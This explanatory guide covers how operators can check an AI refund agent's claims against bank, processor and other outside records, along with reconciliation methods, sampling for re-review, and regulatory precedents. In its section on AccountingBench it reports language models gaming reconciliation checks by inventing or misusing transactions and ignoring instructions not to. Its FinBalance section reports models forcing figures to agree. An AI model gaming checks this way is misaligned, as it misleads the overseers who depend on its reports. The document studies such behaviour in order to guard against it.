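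For an operator checking an agent, a statement downloaded directly from the bank is therefore better evidence than the same figures on a vendor's dashboard. Under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type also cannot make up for poor quality, which is a reason to expect little from a longer harness log. Asking the agent whether it paid a refund resembles what auditors call inquiry, which includes questioning a company's staff. The standard does not accept the staff's answers alone as sufficient evidence.

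### Checking where the effect occurs

A refund passes through the harness, the payment processor and one or more banks before it reaches the customer, and any of them could keep a record. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a classic paper on computer networks, offers a way to choose among these records. It argues that some functions can be carried out completely only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection, where the purpose of the communication is known.

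Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer's disk may return damaged data, a program may make a mistake while copying, the network may lose or change part of the file, or either computer may crash halfway. Engineers could strengthen each step, but even a perfect network would not prevent a disk error. So the receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents. The sending computer compares this with the checksum of the original and accepts the transfer only if they match. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces repeated transfers but does not make the final result more correct.

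Saltzer and colleagues then describe a real failure at MIT, where gateways connected several local networks. The system verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway to the next. Programmers knew this and assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. People repeatedly sent many of an operating system's source files through this gateway, and over time it corrupted some of them. The owners had to find and correct the damage by comparing the files by hand with old listings.

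Confirmations sent from the middle of a chain have a similar limitation. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. Applications had little use for these acknowledgements because they needed to know whether the receiving program had acted on the message. When a payment processor replies that it has accepted an instruction, the retailer learns only that the instruction arrived.

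Intermediaries also have trouble recognising duplicates. A network can discard a second copy that it created itself, but if a program resends its request after a timeout, the network treats the two as separate messages. The retailer's harness makes double payments this way, and the processor may have no way to identify both instructions as the same refund. The retailer can detect the duplicate by comparing the payments with the customer's request.

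A check on the final result also works without knowing what went wrong. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of banks, where the audits that find a withdrawal from the wrong account also find errors caused by faults deep in the database software. The same should hold for AI agents, whose mistakes are harder to predict than those of a file-transfer program.

The paper presents its argument as a guideline and warns that identifying the ends takes care. For a refund, the end is the money arriving in the customer's account, which the retailer cannot see. The closest record the retailer can check is probably its own bank's, after enough time has passed for rejected transfers to come back. Checks at earlier steps remain useful because they catch some errors sooner, such as a refund that was never sent, before the customer has waited a week for it.

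### Medical orders in an unmonitored queue

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a new electronic health record at a hospital in Spokane, Washington. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, found that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for care by June 2021. The system was conventional software supplied by Cerner.

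When ordering a test or appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a list. The list included locations that the software could not match to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the software indicated that the order had gone through but placed it in what Cerner called the unknown queue. Hospital staff did not know the queue existed and could not open it. The hospital's previous system would have rejected the order and alerted the doctor.

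Staff learned of the problem because patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the missing orders four days after the launch, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. For over a year, staff depended on Cerner to send a list of the stranded orders, because VA could not produce the list itself until March 2022.

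Clinical reviewers assessed 1,286 cases and found that the delay had harmed the patient in 149 of them, seriously in 2, moderately in 52 and slightly in 95. In one of the serious cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went to the queue, and nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line with a suicide plan and had to go to hospital.

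Of the undelivered orders, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services. VA's deputy secretary argued that the radiology orders should not be counted because they came from walk-in patients, but the inspector general included them because radiology staff had to deal with each one. The harm figures come from VA's own health service, and the inspectors did not independently verify its data.

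A later disagreement shows why it is important to specify what a claim covers. In June 2022, a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning, the inspectors had found 522 across six medical centres, using a report they generated themselves. The deputy secretary's written response gives 28 as the average for the Spokane hospital in May, so the two figures may partly describe different places.

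VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the launch, but the deputy secretary said Cerner and VA had discussed it. VA OIG recommended a review of how this had happened and closed the recommendation in September 2022 as not implemented.

An AI agent placing orders through such a system would receive the same false confirmation as the doctors and could copy it into its own log. To find the error, the hospital would have to check whether each signed order has an appointment in the schedule of the clinic that was supposed to provide the care. Any order still without an appointment after a few days would need attention, whatever status the ordering screen displayed.

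### Records for the refund agent

The table applies this method to the hypothetical retailer. It also includes a payment with wrong details and a large refund without a manager's approval, two errors that did not occur in the example month.

| Error | Record that would show it | Who writes that record | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund reported but never paid | Bank's record of payments | The retailer's bank | Trace each reported refund to a payment (occurrence) |
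| Refund paid twice | Bank's record of payments | The retailer's bank | Trace each payment to a reported refund (completeness) |
| Wrong amount or wrong card | Original order and bank's record | The shop's order system and the bank | Compare the details of each payment with the order (accuracy) |
| Large refund without approval | Approval log, together with the bank's record | An approval system that the agent cannot write to | Look for an earlier approval of each large payment |
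| Allowed request refused | **No outside record reveals it** | Nobody | Decide a sample of refusals again |
| Excluded request granted | **No outside record reveals it** | Nobody | Decide a sample of granted requests again |

The shop's order system counts as an independent writer only if the agent cannot edit orders. If the agent can edit them, a mistaken edit could make the order match a mistaken refund, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

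If only the agent records an action, the operator can add a second, independent record. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control, such as a gateway, and having it record them. This can add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that intercepted each action before it took effect and kept a protected log. A second record of customers' messages and payments creates a privacy risk, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can read them and for how long.

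A gateway can show that the agent refused a request, but not whether the customer was entitled to the money. Outside records, such as the carrier's record of when the parcel arrived and the customer's original message on the mail server, still help someone decide the case again.

How much of this work needs a person depends on how the retailer has written its rules. Nian and colleagues limit their analysis to rules that a program can check from recorded fields. For example, a program could use the carrier's dates to recheck all 40,000 requests against a rule that customers must ask for a refund within 30 days of delivery. Checking a rule that the item must have been faulty on arrival usually requires someone to read the customer's message and look at the photographs. The retailer could replace such rules with ones that are easier to check, but it would then refuse refunds to some customers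 whose goods were faulty.

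## Reconciling the system's actions with records kept by others

Once the retailer knows which outside records cover its refunds, it can compare them with the agent's log. The bank statement is the most reliable of these records, but it often shows a whole day's card sales and refunds as a single transfer. The payment processor's settlement file lists the individual payments and refunds that went through. The retailer can therefore match each refund in the agent's log against the settlement file, then check the file's daily totals against the bank statement.

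The procedure has seven steps:

1. Download the settlement file directly from the processor, through an account that neither the agent nor its vendor can use. Export the agent's log for the same period, and store both files where the agent cannot change them.
2. Choose a matching key, which is the information that identifies the same refund in both files.
3. Fix the cut-off, the last moment that the run covers, and the tolerance, the largest difference in amount that still counts as a match.
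4. Look for a payment for every refund in the log, and then for a refund for every payment in the processor's file.
5. Add up both files and check that the breaks (the items without a match) explain the whole difference between the totals.
6. Note how long each break has been open, and set a deadline after which someone must investigate it.
7. Have a person outside the team that runs the agent investigate the overdue breaks and close them.

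The settlement file must list completed payments, not accepted instructions, and mark any payment the customer's bank later sent back. Otherwise a rejected refund will look like a successful one.

### Keys, cut-off times and tolerances

The best key for matching the records is an identifier that the shop's returns system assigns to each request and the processor copies into its file. Amounts and dates make poor keys because many refunds share them. Suppose Anna and Ben are each owed 40 dollars on the same day, and the agent pays Ben twice and Anna not at all. A program that matches on amount and date will pair Ben's second payment with Anna's refund and miss both errors.

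Even with a good key, the program has to match each payment with one refund and then exclude both from further matching. Ben's two payments may carry the same request identifier, so a program that only checks whether a payment's identifier appears in the log will accept both. One-to-one matching leaves his second payment without a refund to match.

Because of the cut-off problem, the processor's file has to run several days past the end of the month. The agent reports about 1,000 refunds a day, and if each takes two days to go through, about 2,000 are in transit when the month ends. If both files stopped at midnight on the last day, the program would list all 2,000 as breaks, and the 120 refunds that failed would be hard to find among them. The retailer also has to leave out payments made in the first days of the month for the previous month's refunds. Different clocks cause a similar problem,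 for example if the harness logs in universal time and the processor in local time.

*Transaction Reconciliation*, the documentation for a matching tool from the payment company Stripe, shows how a tolerance works. In its example, a business expects a payment of 50 dollars and the tolerance is 1 dollar. The tool marks the payment as settled if Stripe processed 50 dollars, and as in process if Stripe processed 45. A payment that appears only in the business's data is "open", and one that appears only in Stripe's records is "foreign".

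For refunds in a single currency, the retailer has no reason to accept any difference between the records. With a tolerance of 1 dollar, all 30,000 refunds could be wrong by up to a dollar without being flagged, which could cost the retailer or its customers up to 30,000 dollars a month. If currency conversion makes a small tolerance necessary, the retailer should also add up the differences it accepts. Rounding errors mostly cancel, so a sum that keeps growing in one direction probably has another cause.

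Some correct refunds don't match payments one to one. A customer who paid partly with a gift card may receive two payments for one refund. The program can combine these if they carry the same request identifier, but it should not search freely for any group of payments that adds up to the right amount. Suppose 20 unmatched payments total 1,000 dollars. They form about 1.05 million (2<sup>20</sup>) combinations, but only about 100,000 totals are possible in whole cents, so there are about ten combinations per total on average. A free search could therefore find payments to match almost any difference.

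### The month's refunds, matched in both directions

With the cut-off set correctly, the agent's log contains 30,000 refunds and the processor's file contains 29,940 payments. The difference of 60 is 0.2 percent of the total, and a manager who saw only that figure might blame slow payments.

The program first checks each refund in the log against the processor's file. It finds a matching payment for each of 29,880 refunds and none for the other 120. It then looks for payments in the file that it hasn't matched and finds 60, which are second payments to customers who received their refund twice.

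| Result | In the agent's log | In the processor's file | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Yes | Yes, same amount | 29,880 |
| Amounts differ | Yes | Yes, different amount | 0 |
| Break found from the log | Yes | No | 120 |
| Break found from the processor's file | No | Yes | 60 |

These counts also test the matching program. The matches and the 120 breaks add up to the 30,000 refunds in the log, and the matches and the 60 breaks add up to the 29,940 payments in the processor's file. If either sum came out differently, the program would have lost or repeated some items.

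If a system fails to pay 120 refunds and pays 60 others twice, its count of refunds will differ from the payment records by only 60, because the two kinds of error partly offset each other. An employee who investigates only that difference may stop after finding 60 unpaid refunds, since those explain the whole gap. Another 60 customers would still be waiting for their money, and the 60 duplicate payments would remain undetected.

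Matching dollar totals don't show that the individual refunds match. If the 120 unpaid refunds averaged 40 dollars and the 60 duplicated ones averaged 80, the retailer would have underpaid some customers by a total of 4,800 dollars and overpaid others by the same amount. The totals in the two files would agree to the cent despite 180 errors. Comparing totals is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and reveals large faults, such as a missing day of data.

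### Daily runs and the age of a break

Monthly reconciliation can leave errors undiscovered for weeks. If the retailer reconciles each month's records on the fifth of the next month, a refund that failed on the first will go unnoticed for about 35 days. A daily run with a five-day deadline would detect the same failure in less than a week.

Daily runs can also limit the number of errors. Suppose a change to the harness causes all 120 failures at four a day. A monthly run finds them only after the month ends. If a daily run reveals the first four on day six and engineers fix the fault the next day, about 28 customers are affected.

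In a daily run, most new breaks are only payments in transit. On any morning the retailer will have about 2,000 unmatched refunds, of which perhaps eight will never arrive, and nothing yet distinguishes those eight from the rest. Almost all the good payments match within five days, so the program can ignore a refund until then and send it to a person if it is still unmatched.

The retailer can set the deadline by measuring how long its successful refunds usually take. If 0.1 percent of them miss the deadline, about 30 late but correct payments a month will be flagged alongside the 120 real failures. With a much shorter deadline, false alarms would outnumber real failures, and investigators might start closing breaks out of habit.

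If a payment appears only in the processor's file, the retailer can investigate it the same day, while there is still some chance of recovering the money. The harness normally logs a refund when it sends the instruction, before the processor completes the payment, so a payment without a log entry is unlikely to be a timing difference unless the log export is late or the refund belongs to an earlier period.

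### Reconciliation rules for trading and client money

Financial firms have used conventional software to reconcile automated transactions for years. The closest precedent for AI agents may be algorithmic trading, in which programs place orders without a person reviewing each one. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade this way to reconcile their electronic trading logs with information from trading venues, brokers, clearing members (firms that settle trades), data providers and other outside parties.

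The regulation places this duty among the post-trade controls, which monitor a firm's risks after its programs have traded. According to ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, these controls exist mainly to help firms manage market and credit risk, which requires reliable information. A firm whose log omits some of its orders will miscalculate how much it stands to lose. A separate provision requires firms to carry out the reconciliation as soon as practicable, to keep their records accurate, complete and consistent.

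Firms must also act when one of these controls detects a problem, if necessary by shutting down the algorithm. The retailer could adopt a similar rule for its agent. It usually has about six real breaks a day (four unpaid refunds and two double payments), so it might decide in advance that if there are 30 overdue breaks in one day, it will suspend automatic refunds until someone finds the cause.

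UK rules on client money (money a firm holds for its customers) distinguish two kinds of reconciliation. An internal reconciliation uses the firm's own records to check that it has set aside as much money as it owes its customers. An external reconciliation compares those records with the bank's. A firm with consistent books could pass the internal check even if the money had never reached the bank.

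The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets these rules in its Client Assets Sourcebook (CASS) and extended them to payment and electronic money firms through a new chapter, CASS 15. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA Safeguarding Reconciliations 2026* explains that, since 7 May 2026, these firms have had to carry out both reconciliations at least once each reconciliation day, which is broadly a working day. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes another daily check that money received one day is in a protected account or suitable investment by the end of the next.

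The rules for investment firms, in CASS 7, have been looser about timing. According to Finextra's *CASS 7 Client Money*, an older trade article, they required an external reconciliation as often as necessary and at least once a month. In practice this meant every business day for firms that dealt daily. The same reasoning favours daily reconciliation for an agent that pays about 1,000 refunds a day, but a monthly check could be enough for one that orders office supplies twice a month.

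Investment firms must also record the date of each client money reconciliation and what they did, and the FCA requires them to keep these records for five years. If the retailer did the same, it could later show whether a refund went missing on a day when nobody ran the check, or whether someone saw the discrepancy and closed it.

The rules can also specify which outside records count. BKL's *cass6 and cass7 changes for firms holding client money* reports that, under changes made in 2026, firms may use a system record from Euroclear UK & International's investment fund service to reconcile the assets they hold for clients, subject to conditions. An operator could similarly decide which records count for each of its agent's actions before it starts checking, so that nobody chooses a more convenient record after seeing the discrepancies.

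Firms sometimes defeat the internal check by accident. The compliance consultancy Ocorian describes a common case in which a firm updates its own records from the bank's data, by copying figures from the online account or through an automatic feed. An auditor is then likely to conclude that the internal reconciliation does not rely solely on internal data. Comparing those records with the bank's would also reveal little, because both sets of figures would come from the bank. The retailer would make the same mistake if its harness filled gaps in the log from the processor's file before comparing the two.

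### How Stripe checks its own money movements

Stripe's *Ledger* describes internal checks at the company, which processes payments for other businesses. Its log receives five billion events a day from the company's systems. Nobody can change or delete an entry, so employees correct a mistake by adding entries that reverse the earlier ones. Before they do, a tool shows what effect the correction would have.

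Much of the checking relies on clearing accounts, which hold money temporarily between two events. When a customer pays a business, one event puts the amount into a clearing account, and a later event moves it to the business's balance. The clearing account should then return to zero. If the later event never arrives, the money stays in the clearing account, and a simple search for nonzero balances will find it.

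The same search can find errors that cancel in a total. Suppose Stripe records a charge for business A but releases the money under the name of business B. A's clearing account then has money left in it, and B's is short by the same amount. The two balances add up to zero, but Stripe calculates each business's balance separately, so the error shows up in both accounts.

Checking for zero balances alone won't catch a transaction that never entered the log, so Stripe also checks that every identifier in a source system's database has a matching event in Ledger. It also uses past data to estimate when events should arrive and treats their absence as a possible gap. Each team receives a score for its "aging balances", which are problems that have stayed open over time, along with their dollar value.

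Stripe reports that it fully verifies 99.99 percent of its dollar volume within four days. The remaining 0.01 percent can still be a lot of money. It would be 1.86 million dollars of the 18.6 billion that Stripe says it processed in one period from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Many of the checks are internal, comparing one Stripe system with another, but Stripe also compares its data with reports from banks and other partners.

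When the cause of a break (a mismatch between records) lies outside a team's control, the team can assign the break to someone else and exclude it from its own alerts. This keeps the team's attention on problems it can fix, but the reassigned break can remain unresolved. An operator that copies this feature should therefore count reassigned breaks as open until someone has accounted for the money.

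The retailer could give each request its own clearing account. The returns system would add the refund amount when the agent reports it as paid, and an entry from the processor's file would subtract the amount each time a payment goes through. If the agent reported a 40-dollar refund that was never paid, the balance would stay at 40 dollars. If the refund was paid twice, the balance would be minus 40. The retailer could then find both kinds of error at any time by listing the accounts with nonzero balances.

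### Models that made the accounts agree

AccountingBench, a 2025 experiment, shows what can happen when a system takes part in its own reconciliation. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose, a New York research team, gave language models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their results with a certified accountant's.

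After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's. Errors then accumulated until the balances differed by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars, even though the models had consistently passed the reconciliation checks.

Members of the benchmark team explained in a Hacker News discussion that the checks required models to identify the transactions that made up the difference between the ledger and the bank statement. A model that did not understand the difference could still pass by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones that added up to the right amount. In one log quoted in the discussion, an agent struggling with its figures wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

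The team had told the models not to game the checks. This made gaming less frequent at first, but the models eventually stopped following the instruction. Limited memory does not fully explain the errors, since each month began with a fresh context and the models could look up their earlier decisions and eight months of older transactions.

The experiment covered one company and models that are now more than a year old. Penrose ran each test three times and charted the most accurate run, so a typical run may have been worse. Human bookkeepers also invent entries to make accounts agree, which accountants call plugs. A better model would not fix the flaw in the check, because the model being checked supplied the explanation for the difference and the check tested only whether the sum was right.

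The operator can prevent this by making sure the checked system cannot write to either side of the comparison. For the retailer, this means closing the month's log before anyone opens the processor's file, and giving the agent no way to add or change entries afterwards. The agent should also have no part in choosing the matching keys, pairing refunds with payments or resolving mismatches. If the log needs a correction, a person should enter it separately and leave the original entry in place.

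Even a frozen log contains only what the agent wrote. A stronger check compares payments with the list of requests from the shop's returns form, provided that the agent cannot edit that list. The agent wrote neither of these records, and the retailer needs the log only to explain requests without a payment. This comparison can also reveal requests that the agent never handled. If the form had recorded 40,025 requests while the agent reported 40,000 decisions, 25 customers would be waiting for an answer, and matching the log with the processor's file would find none of them.

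### Using a model to investigate breaks

An operator might still want a language model, either the agent itself or a separate one, to help with the breaks. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It asked six models to produce accounting entries and a balance sheet from sets of invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented businesses. Some sets contained a contradiction, such as two conflicting closing balances, which the model was supposed to report instead of producing accounts.

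In one test, a program calculated the balance sheet that followed from a model's own entries. If the model's reported balance sheet differed, the program returned the differences and allowed one revision. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But the success rate at identifying contradictions fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

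The test contained only 23 contradictory sets, so the 52-point fall represents 12 sets, and the 13-point fall represents three and could be due to chance. Still, Tumpati and colleagues plausibly suggest that showing a model the differences pushed it to make the figures agree when it should have questioned the documents. An agent told to resolve a list of breaks might do the same.

Newer models also struggle with difficult reconciliations. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on accounting tasks at simulated companies. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4 percent of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of the benchmark's 160 tasks correctly in all eight attempts.

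These scores probably understate how well models handle routine work, because the researchers selected companies whose tasks earlier models had found hard. Matching refunds by identifier is much easier, but a conventional program can do it exactly and at almost no cost. A model could still help by gathering the documents a person needs to investigate a break. The person should then close the break based on those documents, not the model's summary.

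### Errors that leave no break

Two records can agree because the same error affected both. In an example task published with APEX-Accounting, the model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with the firm's main accounts. Both showed a balance of zero, and the model concluded that the main accounts needed no correction, subject to a review of some records kept elsewhere.

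The zero was wrong because the firm had booked 23,500 dollars in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as an advance to a client. The amount was therefore missing from both records, and comparing their balances could not reveal it. The model had found the relevant bills but had not opened the document that determined how to treat them.

The retailer's two files can likewise contain the same mistake, for instance when the agent misreads an order and sends the wrong amount. If the processor's file is actually a report that the agent's vendor built from the harness log, even a refund that nobody paid can appear in both.

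The agent's 400 wrong decisions leave no break either, and 100 of them are among the 29,880 matched refunds. To find these errors, someone has to decide a sample of the cases again.

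## Sampling decisions for independent re-examination

Re-deciding all 40,000 of the month's requests at ten minutes each would take the retailer about 6,700 hours, the full-time work of about 40 people. Re-deciding a random sample takes far less time and still gives an estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

The reviewer works from the original evidence and does not see the agent's decision or its summary of the request, since either could sway their judgement. They write down their own decision and the rule behind it, and someone else then compares it with the agent's. A difference is only a possible error until someone determines which decision was right.

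The retailer should draw the sample from the list of requests in its returns system, because the agent's log may omit some. It does this after the agent has decided the cases, so that nobody can give the chosen ones extra care. A computer should choose the cases at random, since people tend to pick ones that look interesting or easy. If a chosen file is missing, the reviewer records that and does not replace it with another case, because the errors may be in the missing files.

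### How many decisions to review

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong decision, this second figure must be no more than 0.05. The smallest sample that achieves this is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

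| Share of decisions that are wrong | Reviews needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.33% | 898 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required number of reviews is approximately 3 divided by *p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The total number of decisions hardly matters. At a 1 percent error rate, the exact calculation gives about 297 reviews for 40,000 decisions and 299 for 4 million.

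If the retailer reviews 299 decisions and finds no errors, an error rate of 1 percent or more is unlikely, because a rate that high would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. A lower rate is still quite possible. At 0.5 percent, which means 200 wrong decisions a month, about 22 percent of samples this size would be clean. Smaller samples are much weaker evidence. At an error rate of 1 percent, 61 percent of samples of 50 would contain no errors.

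A clean sample covers only the period it came from. If the vendor replaces the model on 1 April, the March sample does not measure the new model's error rate. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, the retailer needs 598 reviews instead of 299.

### Separate samples for refusals and grants

Of the agent's 10,000 refusals, 300 (3 percent) were wrong, and of its 30,000 payments, 100 (0.33 percent) were wrong. These 400 errors are 1 percent of all decisions, so a random sample of 299 drawn from all decisions has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. But 47 percent of such samples would contain no wrong payments, and the retailer might conclude that the agent only makes mistakes when it refuses.

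The retailer can instead draw one sample from the refusals and another from the grants. The table compares the two methods when the retailer can carry out 1,200 reviews. Its margins of error are approximate and use a 95 percent confidence level.

| | One pooled sample of 1,200 | Separate samples of 600 each |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | about 300 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals expected | 9 | 18 |
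| Grants reviewed | about 900 | 600 |
| Wrong grants expected | 3 | 2 |
| Margin for the error rate among refusals | ±1.9 points | ±1.4 points |
| Margin for the overall error rate | ±0.56 points | ±0.49 points |

The results of separate samples need weighting before the retailer can combine them. Suppose the reviewers find exactly the expected 18 wrong refusals and 2 wrong grants. Dividing 20 errors by 1,200 reviews gives 1.67 percent, which would mean 667 wrong decisions a month. This is too high because refusals make up half of the reviews but only a quarter of the agent's decisions. The correct method scales up each group by itself:

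- refusals: 18/600 × 10,000 = 300 wrong decisions
- grants: 2/600 × 30,000 = 100 wrong decisions

The total is 400, or 1 percent of 40,000.

Because the sample of 600 grants contained only 2 errors, the true number of wrong grants in the month could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 360. The estimate for wrong refusals is more precise, with a range of roughly 180 to 470.

An equal split is almost ideal here. The most precise overall estimate comes from dividing the reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), the standard deviation of errors in a group with error rate *p*. That means reviewing about 1,706 refusals and 1,729 grants. A retailer that doesn't yet know its error rates can start with an equal split and adjust it after the first month.

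The reviewers should receive the two samples shuffled together. Someone who opens a folder labelled "refusals" already knows what the agent decided.

### Sampling in proportion to value

Simple random sampling gives a 20-dollar refund the same chance of review as a 1,000-dollar one. If the retailer mainly wants to know how much money the agent pays out wrongly, the retailer can give larger refunds a greater chance of review.

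Suppose the month's 30,000 refunds total 1.5 million dollars and the retailer can review 300 of them. A program keeps a running total of the refund amounts. It selects a random dollar from the first 5,000, then every 5,000th dollar, and the reviewer examines each refund that contains a selected dollar. A 1,000-dollar refund has a 20 percent chance of review and a 20-dollar refund has a 0.4 percent chance, whereas a simple random sample would give each a 1 percent chance. The program always selects refunds of 5,000 dollars or more.

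The sample-size formula still works as a guide, with *p* now meaning the share of the money that the agent should not have paid. Each selected refund below 5,000 dollars represents 5,000 dollars of spending, so if 3 of the 300 should not have been paid at all, the retailer has wrongly paid an estimated 15,000 dollars.

Sampling cases in proportion to the recorded amount misses most small errors, even when they affect many customers. It also makes underpayments hard to find. If the agent pays 40 dollars on a request for 400, the recorded amount gives the case a 0.8 percent chance of review, while the requested amount would give it 8 percent. Refusals have a recorded amount of zero, so they have no chance of review. The retailer should weight cases by the amount the customer requested and also review a simple random sample of refusals.

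### How long an error goes unseen

The retailer could review ten random decisions every day instead of waiting for the month to end. At an error rate of 1 percent, the first wrong decision turns up after 100 reviews on average, or ten days. At 0.1 percent, it takes 100 days. The average wait in days is 1 divided by the product of the error rate and the number of reviews per day.

The wait varies a lot around this average. Reviewers have a 50 percent chance of finding an error within 69 reviews, or about a week, but need 299 reviews, or 30 days, for a 95 percent chance. The agent makes about 1,330 decisions a day, 13 of them wrong, so on average it makes around 130 wrong decisions before a reviewer finds one.

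Once the retailer knows that the agent makes some errors, it has to watch for an increase in the error rate rather than for single errors. Suppose it reviews ten refusals a day, or 70 a week. At the usual error rate of 3 percent, the reviewers find about two wrong refusals a week, and six or more in only about one week in fifty. If a change to the agent's instructions raised the rate to 10 percent, they would find six or more in about 70 percent of weeks. An alarm set at six would therefore usually detect the change within a week or two, and would rarely go off when the rate had not risen.

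### Quality control in US food assistance

One of the largest sampling systems of this kind checks decisions in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, and the states decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. State employees and conventional software make these decisions, but the sampling method would work equally well for an AI agent's decisions.

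According to the US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control*, states re-examine about 50,000 cases a year. Reviewers interview the households and check their circumstances against several sources. Federal staff then re-examine about half of the cases.

The states draw separate samples of households that received benefits and of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a state with a caseload of at least 60,000 households to review at least 2,400 paid cases a year. The state can review 1,020 instead if it agrees not to challenge the resulting error rate because the sample was small. For decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits, the minimum in a large state is 800, or 680 with the same agreement. States select cases every month, must give every household an equal or known chance of selection,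 and may not substitute one case for another.

The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* reports that states question whether an average of about 1,000 cases a year can represent everyone in the programme, but the precision of a random sample depends far more on its own size than on the size of the population. If 10 percent of cases contain an error, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 1.9 points whether the state has 100,000 households or 2 million. SNAP's official error rate measures dollars, so its margin is somewhat different. A sample of 1,000 is too small when a state wants separate results for each county or type of error.

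In the separate sample of refusals for fiscal year 2023, 44.5 percent of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits involved some error, including late or unclear notices and procedural mistakes, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases. An operator should decide what counts as an error before the reviews begin, because this choice can more than double the reported rate.

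### Correcting the first reviewer with a second one

Federal reviewers re-examine only part of each state's sample, with a target of 400 paid cases in a large state. USDA uses this smaller set to correct the state's result for the whole sample. The formula for overpayments, in the eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*, is

*y′* = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the average overpayment per case that federal reviewers found in their smaller set, *x* is the average the state found in those same cases, and *X* is the state's average for its full sample. The coefficient *b* estimates how much the federal finding tends to rise when the state's finding rises by one dollar.

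For example, suppose a state finds an average overpayment of 10 dollars in its full sample. In the cases that federal staff re-examine, the state found an average of 9 dollars and the federal staff find 12. If *b* is 0.9, the corrected average is 12 + 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 12.90 dollars. The last term adjusts for the re-examined cases, which happened to contain slightly less error than the full sample. With an average benefit of 300 dollars, the state's overpayment rate rises from 3.3 to 4.3 percent. USDA does the same for underpayments and adds the two rates, so that they cannot cancel out.

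States might also lower their error rates by leaving difficult cases unfinished. If a state completes less than 98 percent of its required sample, USDA adds 2(1 − *C*)*S* to each rate, where *C* is the completed share and *S* is the standard error, a measure of the sample's random uncertainty. With 90 percent completed and a standard error of 1 point, this adds 0.2 points. The adjustment could easily be too small. If the completed cases had an error rate of 5 percent and the missing ones 30 percent, the adjusted rate would be 5.2 percent, while the true rate would be 7.5 percent.

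The retailer could copy the two-stage design by having an outside expert re-examine a third of the cases its own staff have reviewed. It would then know whether its staff tend to be too lenient, without paying the expert to review the full sample. The eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* also lets a state send a disputed case to an arbitrator who was not directly involved in the federal review and who has 20 days to decide it.

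### How states biased their reviews

USDA reported a national error rate of 3.2 percent for fiscal year 2013, the lowest in the programme's history. In September 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General (OIG) published an audit concluding that the review process understated the true rate.

States had a financial reason to find few errors, because low or sharply improved error rates earned bonuses and high rates could bring penalties. All eight states in the audit (in California, some counties) had hired private consultants, who trained reviewers to look for ways to reduce or remove any error they found. In one case, a reviewer had found a $164 overpayment. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support over a longer period than usual and asked about childcare costs the household had not reported when it applied, which reduced the recorded error to $84.

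In seven of the states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55 percent between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 percent. The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), the part of USDA that runs SNAP, objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. OIG accepted that other factors may have contributed, but it found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops.

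Wisconsin later confirmed much of this. According to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, the state admitted that it gave error cases extra scrutiny in order to overturn them, asked households leading questions, and discouraged some from cooperating so it could drop their cases. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) counted nine settlements in the affair by August 2021, worth more than $67 million.

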